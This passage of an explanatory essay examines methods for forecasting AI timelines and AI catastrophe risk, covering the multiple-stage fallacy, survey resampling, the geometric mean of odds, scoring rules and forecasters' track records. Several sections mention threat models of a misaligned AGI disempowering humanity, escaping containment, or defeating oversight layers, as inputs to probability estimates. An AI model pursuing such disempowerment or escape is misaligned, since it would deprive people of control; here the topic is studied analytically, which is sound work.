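| 1 | 50% | 0.600 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.750 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.840 | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.879 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 0.893 | 29.6% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.900 | 17.4% |

A forecaster who raises the probability to 0.75 after the first success and then leaves it there gets 4.5%, which is still far too low. Estimating the common cause directly is easier. Someone who suspects that AI will soon speed up research of every kind can assign that possibility a probability, estimate all ten steps with and without the speedup, and take the probability-weighted average of the two products.

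The steps in the 2043 forecast differ, so their probabilities needn't increase from one step to the next. But the estimate for the fifth step should be conditional on a world that already has human-level algorithms, very fast learning, cheap computation and good robots. A 54% chance that such a world fails to build enough chips and power stations by 2043 seems high, unless the earlier successes come very late.

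### Other routes

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of several steps gives only the probability of reaching the outcome through those steps, even if every conditional probability is correct. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the common mistakes in these forecasts, including both ignoring other routes to the outcome and setting the conditional probabilities too low.

The commenter who raised the Taiwan point noticed that the forecast includes five kinds of event that could stop the world from meeting the deadline but none that could help it do so. His examples of helpful events were an international race to build AGI, an expensive superhuman AI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of getting a world that would otherwise miss the deadline to meet it, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to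 about 14.5%. At 1% each, it is still 3.3%. One of the forecasters replied that they had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that doing so was very reasonable.

The 5% figures are invented, and the commenter acknowledged that rescue may be harder than derailment. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance, most worlds miss the deadline by a wide margin, and those that meet it do so narrowly.

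Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating every step as strictly necessary, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and more capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean by calculating the chance that all five exceed their own means. If the quantities are independent, this method gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2.

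The same thing happens in a compute forecast. Suppose a project needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and a forecaster expects two each from algorithms, chips and spending, with independent, symmetric errors in the three estimates. The chance that each source provides at least two orders of magnitude is 12.5%, but the chance that together they provide at least six is 50%.

The forecasters answered that they were multiplying conditional probabilities and counting only disruptions severe enough to push the result past 2043. Christiano replied that conditioning doesn't solve the problem. He argued that a war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so the 70% is in effect an adjustment for one consideration that lengthens timelines, and a fair list would also include considerations that shorten them.

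The best defence of the low figure is that it applies to a demanding threshold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to change human life and work dramatically in the next two decades, and said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans or for a doubling of world output. If AI must also do nearly all physical work, even brilliant software can't fully make up for a shortage of robots. This supports a lower probability than other forecasters give for easier thresholds, but not one as low as 0.4%, given the concessions about Taiwan and the missing routes.

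### Froolow's sampled worlds

A health economist who writes as Froolow applied the Drake equation method to AI risk. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) estimates the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody invents AGI. It adapts a six-step chain from a 2021 report by Carlsmith. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

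| Step, given the ones before | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

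An aligned AI is one whose goals fit what people want. Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps gives 18.7%, but when Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Froolow then resampled the respondents' answers the way Sandberg and colleagues had resampled published guesses about aliens. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, and the essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

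The products cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Froolow argues that people who use a single number for each step mistakenly assume that high and low answers cancel out.

### The geometric mean of odds

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds, converted back into a probability. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. For forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50%, this method gives 9.4%, compared with an ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 20.3%.

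The geometric mean of odds is a good way to combine people's forecasts for several reasons. It preserves the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which an ordinary mean treats as nearly the same although the chance of failure differs by a factor of 100. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because new evidence that multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor multiplies the combined odds by that factor too. The result is therefore the same whether forecasters combine their forecasts before or after seeing the evidence. Defenders of the method also cite two large empirical comparisons in which it beat both the ordinary mean and the median.

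But Froolow applied it to the sampled products, which the essay describes as worlds we might live in. The overall chance of an event across possible worlds is the ordinary mean of its chances in each world. The 5% of samples with a risk of at least 50% alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

One commenter showed what this would mean for a bet. A player wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so a player who relied on it would turn the bet down.

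In the discussion that followed, Froolow calculated several other averages from the survey.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Sampled products, ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Sampled products, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product, ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

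The second and third rows agree because sampling the steps independently can't change the ordinary mean, so the 5,000 simulations weren't needed to calculate it. The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% when the geometric mean of odds is taken after multiplying the probabilities instead of before. Answers close to 100% raise the mean taken before multiplying, while tiny products lower the one taken afterwards.

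Froolow accepted a reasonable case for the ordinary mean, but said that the distribution mattered more than any single summary of it. In Froolow's example, a house has a 50% chance of fire each year if its wiring is faulty and a 1% chance otherwise. If the chance of faulty wiring is 18% (a figure added here), the average chance of fire is about 10% a year, but no owner should plan for 10%. An owner with faulty wiring should replace it, and one with good wiring can mostly stop worrying, so it is worth checking. The spread also affects the forecast over several years, because the same unknown chance applies every year. The chance of five years without a fire is 79%, whereas a flat 10% a year would give 59%.

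This is a good argument for studying the steps people are most unsure about, and Froolow singles out whether humanity could contain a misaligned AI. But the argument works only if the sampled worlds differ in some fact that we could discover. A 10% risk can be described as an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or as a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%, depending on which facts the forecaster treats as settled. The survey asked for single probabilities, so it can't show which description is right. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% is therefore much less meaningful than the average risk.

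### Disagreement between people

The sampling also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are independent. A commenter imagined an optimist who gives every step a 10% chance and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%. If each is equally likely to be right about everything, the risk is 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the optimist's answers. This is the same problem as in the two-worlds example. If the pessimist turns out to be wrong about the first step, we should also trust their other answers less.

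Froolow found more correlations between answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment. Because of these correlations, keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean in the table of averages, from 9.7% to 17.3%. Froolow regarded an error of this size as tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That's fair for the claim that the distribution is lopsided, but not for a headline figure meant to change how a foundation spends its money.

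A few extreme answers also have a large effect on the result. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Treating disagreement as uncertainty is partly justified, because people's own ranges tend to be too narrow and an outlier may have noticed something everyone else missed. But some of the survey's spread comes from respondents interpreting "alignment" differently, and the spread leaves out any mistake they all share. Froolow acknowledged that the result describes what people interested in AI risk believe, which may differ from the risk itself. Even as a summary of beliefs, 1.6% is odd, because all 44 respondents to a separate 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk gave a higher figure.

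### Who has to get lucky six times

Both forecasts depend on a fixed list of things that must all happen. Froolow's list describes what has to go wrong, so a single low answer makes the world look safe. If the list instead described everything that has to go right, the same sampling method would produce mostly dangerous worlds.

Froolow tested the structure by merging some of the six steps, leaving four. The extremely low products disappeared, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed, which shows that the exact number of steps isn't crucial. The test didn't cover other paths to catastrophe, such as a second AGI that escapes after people have contained the first. Froolow agreed that this kind of structural uncertainty needed a separate study, and noted that the search for published models had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that used the same steps.

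The way a forecaster divides up the possibilities can change the answer, even when they claim to know nothing. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which four layers of protection must all fail before AI destroys humanity. The last two are alignment and human oversight. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight would themselves rely on aligned AI. If half of them do, that half is useless once alignment has failed, which raises oversight's chance of failing to 75% and the overall risk to 9.4%.

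Grossi also considers adding a fifth layer for protections nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of failing, the original risk halves to 3.1%. If it instead consists of four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number to give. A forecaster who believes the unknown protections have a 50% chance of all failing can at least stay consistent by keeping that figure after splitting them into four. Each protection then needs an average chance of failure of about 84%, given that the ones before it have failed.

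## Testing, reading and reporting a distributional forecast

After choosing the inputs and the equation, a forecaster still has to reduce thousands of simulated dates to a few numbers that readers can use and later check.

### What to report

In the earlier example, an uncertain growth rate gave a log-uniformly distributed wait of 5 to 20 years from the end of 2026. Suppose the forecaster adds a 15% chance that available compute never reaches the requirement, perhaps because chip production hits a limit first. A short report could contain these figures.

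| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Late 2032 |
| 25th percentile | Mid-2034 |
| Median | Spring 2038 |
| 75th percentile | End of 2043 |
| 90th percentile | No date |
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 36% |
| Chance by the end of 2040 | 63% |
| Chance by the end of 2050 | 85% |
| Runs that never cross | 15% |

The 90th percentile has no date because only 85% of the runs ever cross the threshold. Percentiles are convenient for comparing two forecasts, while someone with a deadline needs the probability of arrival before it. Both measures are the same on a linear or logarithmic time axis, but the position of a probability curve's peak depends on which axis is used.

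The mean date is useless here because the average over all runs doesn't exist if 15% of them have no date. Some software drops those runs without warning, which gives a mean wait of 10.8 years, or late 2037. That figure stays the same if the share of runs that never cross rises from 15% to 40%, although the median moves from 2038 to late 2042. Entering a large number for the missing dates is no better. The mean is 2051 if the forecaster counts "never" as 100 years and 2186 if they count it as 1,000 years, while the median is the same in both cases.

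A simulation that stops in 2100 can't separate runs that would reach the threshold in 2150 from runs that never would, so the accurate label for both is "not by 2100". Readers also need to know what the threshold is, when the forecast was made, and whether the figures come straight from the model or include a manual adjustment, as Lifland's do.

### Finding the input that drives the spread

A simple sensitivity analysis is to fix one input at its median, rerun the simulation, and measure how much the range of results shrinks. The table shows this for the earlier forecast in which the gap was uniform between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude and the growth rate was log-uniform between 0.3 and 1.2 a year.

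| Uncertain inputs | 90% range of the wait | Chance of crossing within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and growth rate | 4 to 22 years | 11% |
| Growth rate only | 5.4 to 18.7 years | 0 |
| Gap only | 5.5 to 14.5 years | 0 |

Fixing the growth rate narrows the range more than fixing the gap does. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate accounts for 63% of the variance in the wait and the gap for 37%, so better data on growth would help most.

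The last column shows a limit of this method. A crossing within five years requires both a small gap and fast growth, so fixing either input rules it out. Someone who cares mainly about early arrival can learn more by checking which inputs are unusual in the runs that cross early.

If the forecaster enters an input as a single value, that input will appear to have no effect. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and the fixed 10% in the AI 2027 model were both entered this way, and both turned out to matter a great deal. Every constant in the equation needs a range before anyone ranks the inputs by their effect.

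### Rules for scoring a distribution

A good scoring rule has to reward forecasters for being close and for being honest about how close they expect to be. Counting how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges isn't enough, because a forecaster can always succeed by giving enormous ranges. A proper scoring rule solves this problem because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

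The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gave the outcome zero probability scores minus infinity, and good scores on later forecasts can't offset it.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve:

**CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx**

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x. H(x) is 0 for values below the outcome and 1 for values at or above it. The score adds up the squared gap between F(x) and H(x) over all x, so lower is better. For a point forecast, the score equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

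Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey in which 421 people predicted, among other things, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The median answer was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, which is 0.93 doublings higher. The table scores four invented forecasts that all have the survey's median. One is a point forecast, and the other three are lognormal with standard deviations of a factor of 1.25 (narrow), 2 (wide) and 16 (very wide). For both scores, revenue is measured in doublings.

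| Forecast | 90% range ($ billion) | Log score | CRPS | CRPS if revenue had been $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 16 | −∞ | 0.93 | 0 |
| Narrow | 11 to 23 | −3.9 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Wide | 5 to 50 | −1.3 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Very wide | 0.17 to 1,530 | −2.3 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The wide forecast scores best under both rules. The very wide one also contains the outcome, but it spreads its probability so thinly that it does worse than the point forecast on the CRPS. The log score ranks the very wide forecast above the narrow one because it depends only on the density at the outcome, which was tiny in the narrow forecast. The CRPS reverses that ranking because it also rewards probability near the outcome.

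If revenue had been $16 billion, the narrow forecast would have beaten the wide one, so a single outcome can't show which width was right. Over many questions, the forecaster whose stated width matches the usual size of their errors scores best.

If the event never happens in some of a timeline forecast's runs but does happen in reality, the CRPS is infinite, so the scorer has to stop the sum at a fixed year such as 2100. The log score can treat "not by 2100" as one more possible outcome.

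Scoring can also begin before transformative AI arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that it will arrive by a certain year and another gives 1%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, their log scores are −0.11 and −0.01, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%. The second forecaster scores slightly better, but this is only weak evidence against the first. If transformative AI had arrived, the scores would have been −2.3 and −4.6.

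### Errors of centre and errors of width

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for such a result was about 2054.

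Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three had outcomes inside his intervals and two had outcomes far above them. Five forecasts are too few to show that the intervals were too narrow. A forecaster with well-calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time, and one with well-calibrated 90% intervals would do so about 8% of the time. Two of the three successes, on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, also concern the end of 2026 and were still provisional when he wrote.

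The direction of the misses is more informative than their number. Suppose 90% intervals contain only 36% of outcomes. The forecaster may have put the centre in the right place but made the intervals 3.5 times too narrow, in which case about half the misses will fall above the intervals and half below. Or the width may be right and the centre off by two standard deviations, in which case nearly all the misses will fall on the same side. Widening the intervals corrects the first mistake, but correcting the second requires moving the centre.

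Todd underestimated progress in both of his misses, and the errors he describes are in where he centred his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. A mixture of the two trends would have represented that doubt better, because it would have kept a good deal of probability on the fast trend. He also didn't appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

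Forecasts from the 2022 tournament whose inputs Hadshar used erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters gave the results AI achieved on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. If these are probabilities of doing at least that well, three of the four outcomes were above a typical superforecaster's 80% interval, and one was above a typical expert's.

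Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, though. The same superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but didn't clearly beat the algorithm.

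Todd's "almost everyone" also needs qualifying. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
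| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents had unusually short timelines: half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they forecast only half the actual revenue. Many had extrapolated growth of two- or threefold a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Medians don't measure the width of a forecast, and the evidence on width is worse. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% intervals on where AI will stand in 2027. One question was what percentage of human contestants the best system will have beaten in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow and so scattered that at least half of them will miss the result, whatever it is, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer with "0 to 100".

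The AI questions in all these exercises are related, which makes the forecasting record harder to interpret. If general progress is faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue will tend to be too slow together. Four such misses may mostly reflect one mistake about the overall trend.

### Are the numbers too precise?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). Parts of their argument also apply to forecasts of AI timelines.

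Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible foundations for a probability. The first is past cases, as in car insurance, but they argue that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is a trusted theory, as with asteroid impacts, where physics and thousands of small impacts allow an estimate for large ones. They find the assumptions behind estimates of AI's compute requirement, such as that it equals the brain's, far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimate. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

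A good track record wouldn't settle which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Their calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. Scoring both on the same events would remove most of the noise and cut the log-score figure to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still impractical. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation in the tournament's data between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks.

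This argument is strong against treating 1% and 0.01% as measurements, but weaker against timeline forecasts, because many of their inputs have historical data and intermediate milestones arrive every few months. AI as Normal Technology accepts forecasts of milestones for this reason, provided the outcome is unambiguous, and does not object to companies and individuals using forecasts privately. It argues that a government must be able to justify the numbers it relies on when it restricts people's freedom.

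Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. That objection seems right, because rejecting every estimate gives no reason to assume the risk is low.

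A milder criticism is that numerical forecasts are acceptable but should be no more precise than the evidence supports. A forecaster who can't justify choosing a median wait of 10 years over 13 should report both and carry both through the calculation. In the first example of this section, that might turn a 36% chance by 2035 into "somewhere between 20% and 40%". The range more accurately describes what the forecaster knows. But it leaves some decisions unsettled, because a plan worth carrying out at 40% may not be worth it at 20%, and the forecaster then has to choose on other grounds.

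### Planning for a wide range

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's March 2026 essay on broad timelines, sees wide uncertainty as a reason to plan differently. He warns against two misuses of it. A minister who hears that both early and late arrival are credible may pick the one they prefer, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left.

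Ord recommends some extra preparation for early arrival, because the world would be least ready then. He thinks governments do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may instead neglect the later dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans built around today's politicians and companies would then be of little use, but a new research field or organisation would have had time to grow.

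Ord considers a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. It is still worth writing if it would otherwise be at least 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project.

In the replies to the Forethought essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people should have wide distributions but thought most of them should still focus on early dates. He gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in less than five years. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival makes more difference if that scenario occurs, because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. He added that such work tends to remain useful if AI arrives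 late.

Probability and leverage are separate quantities, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had stressed two months earlier. The table shows how many times as valuable a five-year project must be, compared with a quick one, to be the better choice. It assumes the five-year project is worthless if AI arrives within the five years.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage | Quick work counts triple if AI arrives early |
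|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. A slow project that is three times as valuable would still be worth choosing under every combination except the last. So Ord and Greenblatt can disagree about both numbers and still give many people the same advice. For everyone else, the leverage matters as much as the date.

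Another reader thought that Ord should have reduced his uncertainty at least to something like Lifland's, and suspected that timelines this broad are a worse mistake than including absurd parameter values in a sound model. The objection has some merit, because an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years avoids overconfidence partly by giving up information, and scoring rules penalise that, as the very wide revenue forecast shows. But forecasters should narrow an interval because of evidence, and the reader offered none that would rule out the late dates.

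### When one number is enough

A scenario needs a single date, because its events have to happen in some order. AI 2027 was a useful scenario of this kind, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But readers may mistake the scenario's date for a prediction, and Ord expects some of them to dismiss its authors once 2027 has passed.

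Single values are also enough for a quick check of scale. Multiplying the reported number of chips by the length of the training run showed that the compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra was plausible. Similarly, if a project is estimated to be ten orders of magnitude short of its requirement and nobody's estimates are off by more than three, the project clearly falls short.

The same applies to any decision that no plausible value would change. Someone whose five-year project is ten times as valuable as the alternative can stop at the table of leverage, without working out whether the chance of early arrival is 20% or 50%. *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, goes further and advises people who change their plans whenever a new model shortens the forecasts to find a more robust plan. That is sensible when such a plan exists and sacrifices little. When the robust plan is much worse than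 the best plan for either early or late arrival, the choice depends on the probabilities, so the forecaster needs the distribution.
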